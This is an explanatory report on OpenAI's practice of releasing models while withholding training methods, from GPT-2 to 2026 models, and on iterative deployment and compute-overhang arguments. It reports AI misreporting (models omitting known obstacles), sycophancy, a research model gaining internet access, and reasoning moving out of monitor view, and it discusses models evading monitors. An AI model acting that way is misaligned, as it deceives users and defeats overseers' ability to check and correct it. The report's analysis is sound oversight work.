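# Releasing AI models to the public while keeping training methods secret

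## What OpenAI releases, what it withholds, and how the policy arose

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the GPT language models behind it. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can then write, translate, answer questions and produce software. Since 2023 OpenAI has offered the public increasingly strong models, mostly for a fee, while withholding nearly everything another laboratory would need to reproduce them.

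OpenAI defends both releasing its models and keeping its methods secret partly on grounds of safety. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made the case for release in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay of February 2023. He argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI, by which OpenAI then meant AI systems generally smarter than humans) is better than a sudden one, and that putting models into use one step at a time lets the developer and everyone else find the problems and adapt before AI becomes far more powerful. The case for secrecy is that detailed knowledge of how to build such models would help reckless or hostile people build dangerous ones. OpenAI made that case in half a sentence of its technical report on GPT-4, issued in March 2023.

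### The layers of a release

A model release has about nine parts, and the developer can share or withhold most of them independently, though people tend to call the whole model open or closed.

The outermost layer is a chat product such as ChatGPT. Users see little besides the model's answers, while the developer can log what they do and change or withdraw the model at any time. An API (application programming interface) gives similar access to other people's software. A program sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, and its owner pays by the token, a unit of text usually somewhat shorter than a word. The API matters more to outside researchers than the chat product because it lets them run thousands of test questions.

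The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a model is called open-weight if anyone can download them. Whoever has the weights can run the model on their own machines, retrain it, remove its safeguards and study its internal workings, and the developer cannot take the weights back. OpenAI has released the weights of its gpt-oss family and of two models derived from it that sort content according to a safety policy. It does not release the weights of its frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability reached so far.

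Newer models also write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The developer may show, summarise or hide the trace. The developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards in a document called a system card.

The remaining layers are the architecture (how the model arranges its computation and how many weights it has), the data, the compute (how much calculation the training took and on what hardware) and the tuning (the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant). Together with the algorithms, these make up the training method, which is everything needed to reproduce a model apart from its weights. Anyone who downloads published weights has that one model immediately and almost for free. If the method is published instead, people have to pay for the compute before they have a model, but they can also use what they learned to build the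 next one.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI's first public experiment in withholding concerned weights much more than methods. *Better language models and their implications*, which OpenAI posted in February 2019, announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights). OpenAI declined to release the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It instead released a much smaller version, a technical paper and the code for generating text, and withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code.

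OpenAI still described the data in nearly enough detail for others to recreate it. It had collected eight million web pages, about 40 gigabytes of text, by following links posted on the forum Reddit that other users had rated at three points or more. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped only to keep their number small at first and give the field time to discuss the issues. It also quoted its charter, written the year before, in which it had predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

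In May 2019 OpenAI named its scheme "staged release". It would publish a family of models from smallest to largest, giving people time after each release to study the effects. It had released the 117-million-parameter version in February. In May it released the 345-million version and gave the two larger ones, of 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters, to selected partners in AI and security research. In deciding what to release in May, OpenAI considered how easily each size produced coherent text, how soon others would replicate it, and any evidence of real-world use. It also published about 250,000 sample outputs for each model and setting so that researchers could study how to detect machine-written text. According to OpenAI's six-month follow-up, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI similarly withheld the large versions of GROVER, a comparable model they had built.

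OpenAI completed the staged release in November 2019 by publishing the full model with its weights and code. Other developers had already released larger models, so the delay offered little protection by then, but OpenAI said it had kept to the plan to give the field a complete test case. The company has since called its initial caution excessive, but its former head of policy research disputes this, The Decoder reported.

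With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI reversed the arrangement by describing the model in detail but withholding its weights. The paper by Tom Brown and colleagues gave the parameter count (175 billion), the number and width of the layers, the compute, and the share of training text from each of five datasets. It identified two of the datasets only as collections of books called Books1 and Books2, but a well-funded laboratory could still work from the description, and several did. In June 2020 OpenAI opened an API to a limited group of testers, and later that year it began to charge. OpenAI gave both a commercial and a safety reason for selling access instead of publishing the weights. Revenue would pay for research, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can cut off people who misuse it. Both reasons seem to have been true, and they have been hard to separate since.

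OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) counts ChatGPT and GPT-4 as the company's two major milestones. ChatGPT was free at first, and OpenAI presented it as a research preview that would help the company learn the model's strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment, in which it releases successive models to users, learns from their use, and applies the lessons to the next release. The approach resembles the staged release of GPT-2, except that OpenAI published model weights at each stage of that release, while ChatGPT users receive only the model's answers.

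### The list of omissions in the GPT-4 report

In the February 2023 essay on AGI, OpenAI still listed open-sourcing models among the ways it meant to promote the use of AI, though it also promised to become more cautious as its systems came closer to AGI. It released GPT-4 in March, giving paying ChatGPT users immediate access and letting developers join a waiting list for the API. In the scope section of the accompanying *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declines to disclose the model's architecture (including its size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, or anything "similar". It gives as its reasons "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

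OpenAI's disclosures about GPT-4's training fit in two sentences. GPT-4 is a Transformer-style model, like almost every large language model, and it learned to predict text by training on publicly available data and data licensed from third parties. OpenAI then tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

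OpenAI was much more forthcoming about the finished model. It reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. Human raters who did not know which model had written which answer preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts that users had submitted to ChatGPT and the API. A long system card covered bias, disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity and other risks. *GPT-4 Technical Report* also contained a commitment to independent auditing and a plan to share further technical details with third parties who could advise on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

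One passage shows how OpenAI could publish a result and keep the method behind it. Before the main training run had got far, its researchers predicted how well GPT-4 would do. They measured the final loss L of much smaller models, that is, how badly each predicted a held-out body of text, and fitted a curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

in which C is the training compute and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Models trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute were enough to predict its loss accurately. OpenAI called such forecasts important for safety, since a developer can plan better if it knows roughly what it is about to build, and it hoped that they would become a common goal in the field. But it drew the chart on a scale where GPT-4's compute equals 1, so a reader can confirm that the forecast worked and still not learn how much compute went in. Nor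 did OpenAI publish the infrastructure and optimisation methods to which it credited the predictability. Here the withheld method was itself, on OpenAI's own account, useful for safety.

Two papers judge the document differently, and both judgments are right because they concern different kinds of information. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the model series, credits it with setting a precedent for reporting benchmarks, safety findings and limitations together. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), which appeared the same month as GPT-4, criticizes it for omitting almost all the details needed to understand the architecture.

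### What comes with a model in 2026

OpenAI's latest model is GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on November 17, 2026, with a cheaper model called Sol. According to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, both models were available that day to paying users of two OpenAI products and to developers through the API, where Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Its parent model, GPT-6 Astra, went to a limited set of organisations on September 3 and to paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

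The system cards have grown long and often unflattering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, and that its reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the newer card, Mowshowitz (2026) highlights OpenAI's admission that both 6.2 models more often left out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI would be unlikely to include this if its system cards were only advertising.

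The GPT-6 Astra card contains almost no information about the training method. Its section on data and training gives no size, architecture or amount of compute, and it describes the data in a single sentence about "diverse datasets" and filtering. For the previous generation, GPT-5.6, OpenAI described the data in four sentences and listed the broad sources.

OpenAI now describes its training data more fully in a separate document, because European law requires it. The European Union's AI Act obliges every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content on an official template, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI did not do so at first. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, a critique of how developers responded to the rule, found that GPT-5 came out days after the duty took effect with only a very brief description of its data.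 OpenAI did fill in the template for GPT-6 Astra. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the top bracket on the form, and more than a billion images. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, and describes the rest of the data by category. It also confirms that OpenAI trained the model on text generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and on some conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' privacy settings. The summary also covers later releases in the same model's lifecycle, which presumably include GPT-6.2 Astra.

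What is publicly known about the architecture came from the press. Before the September launch, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved the model's performance but meant that less of its thinking would be visible. Other outlets identified it as recurrent depth, in which each token passes through the same layers several times instead of passing once through a stack of layers, as in an ordinary Transformer. On many reasoning tasks, a block of k layers run L times can come close to the performance of an ordinary model with k × L layers, while storing the weights of only k layers. The worry is that reasoning would move from the written trace, where a monitor can read it, into the network. Kahn (2026) explains this for a general audience in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent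 depth"?*

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company was committed to keeping its models' written reasoning interpretable. He also said that the chain of computation in OpenAI's most advanced models, including Astra, is at most about twice as deep as GPT-4's, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 in *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026). This offers some reassurance, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't calculate the actual limit. A week after the reports, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026), a technical explainer by a machine-learning researcher, still listed Astra's architecture as a rumour.

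OpenAI's most recent tightening concerns reasoning traces. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI posted on November 20, 2026, treats the protection of exact traces as a matter of cyber safety. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O’Shei objects that customers pay for those tokens and need to see them to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

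The table compares the four generations. The last column's entries on architecture, data, compute and tuning come from the documents for GPT-6 Astra.

| Layer | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-6 Astra and 6.2 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | None | None at launch | ChatGPT, paid tier | ChatGPT, paid tiers |
| API | None | Yes, limited testing and then paid | Yes, waiting list at first | Yes, paid |
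| Weights | Released in stages, complete by November 2019 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Reasoning traces | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Exact traces withheld |
| System card | None; separate writing on misuse | None; discussion of risks in the paper | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture | Published | Published, with size | "Transformer-style"; size withheld | Not stated |
| Data | Recipe described; a subset released | Datasets and their shares described | Two broad categories | Categories and size brackets, under EU law |
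| Compute | Not stated | Published | Withheld | Not stated |
| Tuning | None | None at launch | Type named, details withheld | Type named, details withheld |

Since 2019, OpenAI has disclosed more about how its models behave and less about how it makes them, except for the data, where a law required some disclosure.

### Five conditions

A company with no interest in safety would also sell access to its models and keep its training methods secret. Observers can therefore infer little from the policy alone about why OpenAI adopted it or whether it is a good one, and testing the two safety claims requires looking beyond the policy itself.

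Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. It is slow if it takes years and fast if it takes months or less. A compute overhang is computing power that already exists but nobody yet uses to train AI, so progress could jump once somebody does. A capability overhang is a set of abilities that models already have but people have not yet discovered or put to use. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Releasing a model therefore conflicts with keeping its training secret, because anyone allowed to use the model can try to copy its abilities this way.

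If the following five conditions all hold, releasing models and hiding methods can be parts of one safety strategy. Each condition can hold to a greater or lesser degree. The conditions are this report's own, not a standard that OpenAI has adopted.

1. Use reveals failures while they are still cheap. The public has to run into problems that the developer's own tests missed, at a stage when the harm is small and someone can repair it. If a type of failure first appears in a model that can do grave damage, its release was the accident and not the warning.

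2. Public models stay close to the frontier. People can only learn from and adapt to the models they can actually use. The release gap, the difference in capability between a developer's strongest internal model and its strongest public one, has to stay small, or the lessons will be about yesterday's systems.

3. The withheld methods would raise risk if they spread, and secrecy really delays them. Some methods make models safer or easier to oversee, and hiding those does harm. And where rivals rediscover a method within months, or distil its results, the developer has given up outside scrutiny in exchange for a short delay.

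4. The lead so gained is spent on safety. Lead time is how long a developer stays ahead of its nearest rival at a given level of capability. It can spend those months on testing and repair, or on getting further ahead. This condition pulls against the need to keep public models near the frontier, since a developer that holds a model back for longer testing widens the release gap while it does so.

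5. Outsiders can check enough without the methods. They need not be able to rebuild a model, but they do need enough access and evidence to notice if use is teaching the developer nothing, if the release gap is growing, or if the lead is going into the next product. Otherwise the public has only OpenAI's word that the other conditions hold.

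## How public use is meant to produce safety knowledge

OpenAI's case for learning from public use rests on its view of how AI will progress. *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from early 2025, compares two possibilities. If progress is discontinuous, AI systems solve toy problems until one suddenly transforms everything, and developers can only practise for that moment by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. If progress is continuous, the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI used to expect a sudden leap but now expects continuous progress, and it argues that under those conditions "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

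Public use of a current model can help make future models safer only if the two have similar faults. OpenAI has good evidence that public use reveals faults its own tests missed, but much less evidence that the lessons apply to future models.

### The steps of the loop

Safety testing begins before anyone outside the company has the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, staff test whether a new model has reached certain levels of dangerous ability. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added alignment tests, which check whether a model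 behaves as its developers intend, and required a model to pass them before even internal use.

A small group of people then gets the model. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes this process in the early years of the API. GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, both began as private betas, and OpenAI tested unfamiliar uses in pilots with a few customers. A developer can also restrict one part of a model and release the rest. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that shortly before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI decided to restrict access to the model's strongest hacking abilities.

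OpenAI now treats use by its own employees as a separate stage between research and public release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI posted in November 2026, covers all three stages. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). During research, the model trains without live internet access. Employees then use it for real work, with access to the internet and the company's own systems. OpenAI examines the alerts from that period before releasing the model to the public.

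Wide access lets far more people use a model, including for purposes the developer did not think of. OpenAI looks for failures with automated monitors, which by November 2026 covered most uses inside and outside the company. It also hears about failures from users, journalists and its own staff. To repair a failure, it may withdraw an update, retrain the model, add a filter, close an account or write a clearer rule. It then turns the failure into a test for later models, because fixing one product otherwise teaches a developer little that will help with the next.

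### How many uses it takes to find a failure

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, and that one use has no influence on another. A single use goes well with probability 1 − p, and n uses all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The failure therefore appears at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in each use, a thousand test conversations have only about a 1% chance of producing it. A million uses will almost certainly produce it, about ten times on average.

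Someone also has to recognise the failure. A user who gets bad medical advice may never find out that it was bad, and a user who enjoys flattery may not want to complain. If a failure occurs with probability p in each use, and people recognise it with probability q, the chance of at least one recognised failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − pq)^n. The table uses a p of 1 in 100,000 and a q of 1 in 10.

| Uses | Failures on average | Chance of at least one failure | Chance that someone recognises one |
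|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | More than 99.99% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | Practically certain | More than 99.99% |

If people recognise a fraction q of failures, an average of 1/q failures happen up to and including the first one recognised, however rare the failure is. The developer learns of the problem after about ten failures if people recognise one in ten, and after about a thousand if they recognise one in a thousand.

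Wide use makes a rare failure easy to find, but it also means that the failure happens to many people while the developer works on a repair. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them had held only one conversation a week, a failure that occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations would have happened 5,000 times a week.

A developer needs the public for its variety as well as its numbers. OpenAI can generate a million test conversations automatically, or get a million uses from 5,000 employees who each use a model 200 times, but it can't easily reproduce the public's variety. The formula holds only if p is the same in testing as in use, and often it isn't. If a failure arises only when a lonely person talks to the model every night for weeks, p is zero in a short test, and no number of short tests will reveal the failure.

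### What OpenAI has learned from use

In 2022, OpenAI published lessons from nearly two years of offering its API. The company had prepared for the dangers that researchers had predicted, chiefly political disinformation from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a code-writing model. It detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation, including spam promoting dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI did not report how many users it had checked, so readers cannot work out from this count how common misuse was.

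Use of GPT-3 also disproved one of OpenAI's ideas about preventing misuse. OpenAI had limited how much text the model could produce at a time because past influence campaigns had employed people to write long misleading articles. A pilot study of longer outputs found that the limits had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules. The company came to suspect that short posts that spread or boost misleading content were the greater risk.

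These discoveries led OpenAI to change its tests. It had found that academic benchmarks often failed to reflect the problems it saw in practice, since some measured a single kind of bias and others used multiple-choice questions to test a model that people use for writing. It built new measures of toxic text, along with classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) for content such as hate speech and self-harm, and used both to improve the training data of later models. The loop worked as intended, even though access was still fairly restricted. OpenAI had only recently ended the API's waiting list when it published the lessons, so it probably learned many of them from users it had admitted in batches.

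The best-known case reflects less well on the process. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained widely, and some reported that ChatGPT was supporting delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI began to restore the earlier version on April 28.

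The update looked good in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update.

In the formula, p was large and q was close to zero. A thousand test conversations must have contained plenty of flattery, but nobody was scoring it. OpenAI recognised the problem after public release, though a suitable test or more attention to the expert testers could have revealed it earlier. OpenAI seems to have drawn much the same conclusion. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), it resolved to test for behavioural faults as it would for any other safety risk, and the Marketing AI Institute reports that it pledged to let sycophancy block a launch.

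Learning from use also helped to cause the fault. OpenAI admitted in its first explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The programmer Simon Willison, who quotes the explanation in a blog post, calls it "relatively thin" (Willison 2025). People tend to approve of answers that please them, so a developer that trains on their approval will get a more pleasing model, and its usual measures of satisfaction will then make the update look like a success. Data from users therefore provides safety knowledge only if the developer measures something other than what users like.

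The October 2025 figures on mental distress are a stronger argument for wide release. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and 0.15% of emotional dependence on the chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, this comes to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. OpenAI cautioned that the estimates are rough and the groups overlap.

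By the formula, a random sample of a thousand users has a 78% chance of including at least one who shows signs of suicidal thinking. But a developer's testers are not a random sample of its users, and the conversations they invent cannot show how many real people are in distress. OpenAI probably could not have learned this without a very large number of public users.

OpenAI then worked with more than 170 mental health experts to repair the model's responses and reduced inadequate ones by 65–80%, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Heise's *ChatGPT: OpenAI improves responses to sensitive questions* reports that, on a test of 1,000 difficult conversations, the new version of GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the previous version. Inadequate answers on that test therefore fell by about 60%, from 23% to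 9%. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were hard, so applying the 9% to all distressed users would exaggerate the remaining problem. The company also wrote the standard for a good answer, and a better score does not prove that users fared better afterwards.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a more recent case, in which limited, monitored use within the company exposed unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed in a long-running model. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, strengthened its safeguards and then restored limited access. It takes this as support for iterative deployment, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. The case supports releasing a model in steps, but it is not evidence for releasing one to the public, since a few employees were enough to find the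 problem.

Developers can sometimes find a model's safety problems through tests, without needing the public or even employees to use it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly on alignment tests. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

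Wide release has mostly taught OpenAI about people, including how many are in distress, what they ask for, and which misuses are common. Limited access and testing have taught it more about how a model behaves when given real tools and a long task. This weakens the case for releasing the strongest model to everyone, because a developer can learn a good deal about the public from a slightly weaker one. It can't learn everything that way, though, because people may use a stronger model for things they would never have tried with a weaker one.

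### Harms that the loop catches too late

Learning from public use requires at least one failure, and even one is too many if the harm is grave and irreversible. OpenAI defines a systemic risk as one in which a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. For harms on that scale, the developer has to rely on tests, theory and near misses. The *Preparedness Framework* already reflects this by requiring safeguards for Critical models during development, regardless of release plans.

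Smaller harms can be just as irreversible for the person who suffers them. OpenAI reports that a court has combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intend to file more. The courts have not yet decided what part ChatGPT played. Still, withdrawing an update, as OpenAI did within days with GPT-4o, cannot reverse a decision that someone made after a conversation.

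A developer also does not always control when exposure begins. In July 2026, an incident during OpenAI's testing involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios reported that OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test and believes they would have prevented the incident. OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments were not enough to contain highly capable models. Outsiders can therefore be harmed by incidents that developers learn from, even before a model is released.

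Slow harms, by contrast, may go unnoticed. Users spotted the GPT-4o update within days because ChatGPT's tone changed for all of them at once. If a model makes people a little more dependent each month, no single conversation shows the harm and there is no sudden change to notice. Detecting it requires following the same people over time and comparing them with similar people who do not use the model. The distress figures only estimate how many users show signs of distress in a week, so they don't show whether ChatGPT made those users worse, made them better or had no effect.

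OpenAI published those estimates almost three years after it released ChatGPT. In a later post about using the context of a conversation to spot danger, OpenAI said that recognizing risks that become clear only over time is "a difficult, long-term challenge". It has since developed tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. These address part of the problem, but they can't show how such conversations affect people's lives.

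A model might also behave well only until the stakes are high, either because it conceals what it would do with more power or because it has never had the opportunity to do serious damage. Suppose one use in ten million gives a model such an opportunity. A million uses then have only about a 10% chance of including one, so a spotless record over them is almost no evidence about how the model would act if it had the opportunity. The record is good evidence about ordinary requests, but a developer could easily mistake it for evidence about high-stakes ones too.

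OpenAI responds to this kind of uncertainty by stacking several defences, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. If each of four defences fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all four fail together one time in 10,000. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz doubts that the failures are independent. A model capable enough to get around its training may also be able to get around the tests, the monitors and the enforcement, because these take much the same skills. In the worst case, the four always fail together and the risk is one in ten again. Mowshowitz would count the four layers as perhaps one effective second chance. Ordinary use provides little evidence about who is right, because it mostly tests the defences against models and people that are not trying very hard to get past them.

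A lesson that is correct today may not apply to the next model. OpenAI concedes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that insights from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. The GPT-4o update came close to that ideal because it was one of a handful of major updates to the same model, and OpenAI could go back to the previous version. The long-running model of 2026 did not come close. OpenAI's tests, designed for shorter tasks, missed its failures, and what the company learned about medical spam in 2021 would have been of little use.

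### The dispute over the burden of proof

*How we think about safety and alignment* cites GPT-2 as an example of the caution suited to a world where AGI arrives in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and the first-named author of its 2022 lessons, objected that this rewrote history. Brundage argued that the decision to withhold GPT-2 had nothing to do with expecting such a leap, that the staged release foreshadowed iterative deployment, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution.

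Brundage worried more about what the revised history would justify. In comments that Nolan quotes, he complained that OpenAI seemed to be setting up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and a developer needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before doing anything except "keep shipping".

The arithmetic gives this objection some support. A thousand test conversations without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. At 500 million conversations a week, a rate just below that would mean nearly 1.5 million failures a week. Before release, critics often cannot prove that a model is dangerous and developers usually cannot prove that it is safe, so the outcome depends on whether the model is released by default. Releasing a model and watching it closely seems a reasonable default for a flattering chatbot that its developer can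 withdraw in three days, but it is a poor one for a model that could do damage on the scale described in OpenAI's definition of systemic risk.

OpenAI did not respond to Fortune, which published Nolan's article, but it did change the passage about GPT-2. In the earlier version, which Mowshowitz quotes, expecting a leap leads developers to treat current systems with a level of caution "disproportionate to their apparent power". The current version uses the phrase "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" and adds the word "initially" to the statement that OpenAI did not release GPT-2. The changes make the passage fairer to what happened in 2019, but it still presents GPT-2 as an example of discontinuous thinking, the claim Brundage rejects most firmly.

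Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on catastrophic AI risks, went further than Brundage and accused OpenAI of "reckless experimenting on the public". The accusation is too sweeping for the early API, where OpenAI admitted users gradually and watched what they did. It is more accurate for the GPT-4o update, which went to hundreds of millions of people after some of OpenAI's testers had expressed unease.

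Mowshowitz accepts more of OpenAI's position than either of them, agreeing that making models available does more good than harm for now, given proper precautions. But Mowshowitz thinks progress has already come in jumps and that the most important ones are still ahead. GPT-3, GPT-4 and the first reasoning models are plausible examples of past jumps. At a future one, safety methods may stop working just as failures become far more dangerous. Mowshowitz therefore considers iterative deployment valuable only if the developer uses it partly "to figure out when to stop". GPT-2 was a good example, since OpenAI could learn what people would do with such a model before giving up control of the weights.

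Mowshowitz also thinks that OpenAI releases models primarily for business reasons, and that safety reasons currently favor release too. If so, the test of OpenAI's motives will come when business and safety favor different choices, because a company that mainly wants to learn will stop releasing models once learning this way causes too much harm.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that the risks of some future model might outweigh the benefits, and that it might then limit the model to controlled settings or trusted users, or release only tools that the model had developed. It acted on some of this in 2026, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after its monitors detected that a research model had gained limited internet access. In November OpenAI acknowledged that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases,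 EconoTimes reported.

The company has also moved closer to Brundage's position on the burden of proof. In September 2026 OpenAI promised to press for international ways to decide when AI development should slow or stop. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from the same month, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

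That is a considerable change from 2025, when OpenAI emphasised learning from deployment over "just theoretical principles". Under the newer proposal, a developer would have to make its argument before the model is finished, when there are no users to learn from. For now, OpenAI judges its own arguments. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not be the one to make such a decision.

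## The argument that building sooner avoids a sudden jump

Developers learn most from public use when each model is only a little stronger than the last. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman argued that AI is more likely to advance in such small steps if AGI comes soon, because there will be less spare computing power. If developers wait, the world will keep making chips, and whoever eventually builds AGI can use a huge stock of them at once. If developers build it early, they will already be using most of the suitable chips, so further progress will have to wait for new factories and data centres.

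### From four premises to a reason to hurry

Altman sorted the possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late, and by whether the takeoff that follows is slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, thought that the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. The reasoning has four premises:

1. A slow takeoff is safer than a fast one, because it gives people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.
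2. Takeoff is likely to be slower if the compute overhang is small when AGI arrives.
3. The compute overhang is likely to be smaller if AGI arrives soon.
4. Developers can coordinate more easily if AGI arrives soon.

These premises alone don't justify hurrying, because building AGI early also leaves less time to prepare. Building it later with an equally slow takeoff would be better, because people would have extra years beforehand. To justify hurrying, Altman also needs to claim that waiting makes a slow takeoff much less likely, and that time during the takeoff is more useful than the time lost before it.

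There is a reasonable case that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. Chip technology might improve suddenly, investors might sharply increase funding, or a government might cap the size of training runs and later lift the cap. Each would let developers scale up abruptly. Coordination might also get harder. In 2023 only a handful of companies, all Western, could build a frontier model. Most acknowledged that AI could be very dangerous, and they needed so many chips that they could hardly have trained such a model in secret. Cheaper chips and bigger profits would attract newcomers, some in China and some less cautious.

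Time during the takeoff might be worth more for several reasons. Safety researchers could experiment on systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones, and could use each generation of models to help make the next one safe. Legislators tend to act after something has happened, and the public can only get used to tools that exist. Suppose hurrying costs b months before the takeoff and adds d months to it, and a month is worth v₁ before the takeoff and v₂ during it. Hurrying is then worthwhile if

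d × v₂ > b × v₁

If hurrying brings AGI forward by a year and stretches the takeoff by six months, it is only worthwhile if a month of takeoff is worth more than twice as much as a month now. Nobody has measured either value. Some safety work also has to be done in sequence, and having better models to study wouldn't let researchers fit ten years of it into two. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by the AI-risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes this objection and adds that nobody yet knows how to make an AI robustly care about what its designers intend, a problem that growing more AIs sooner does not solve.

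### A two-year halt in numbers

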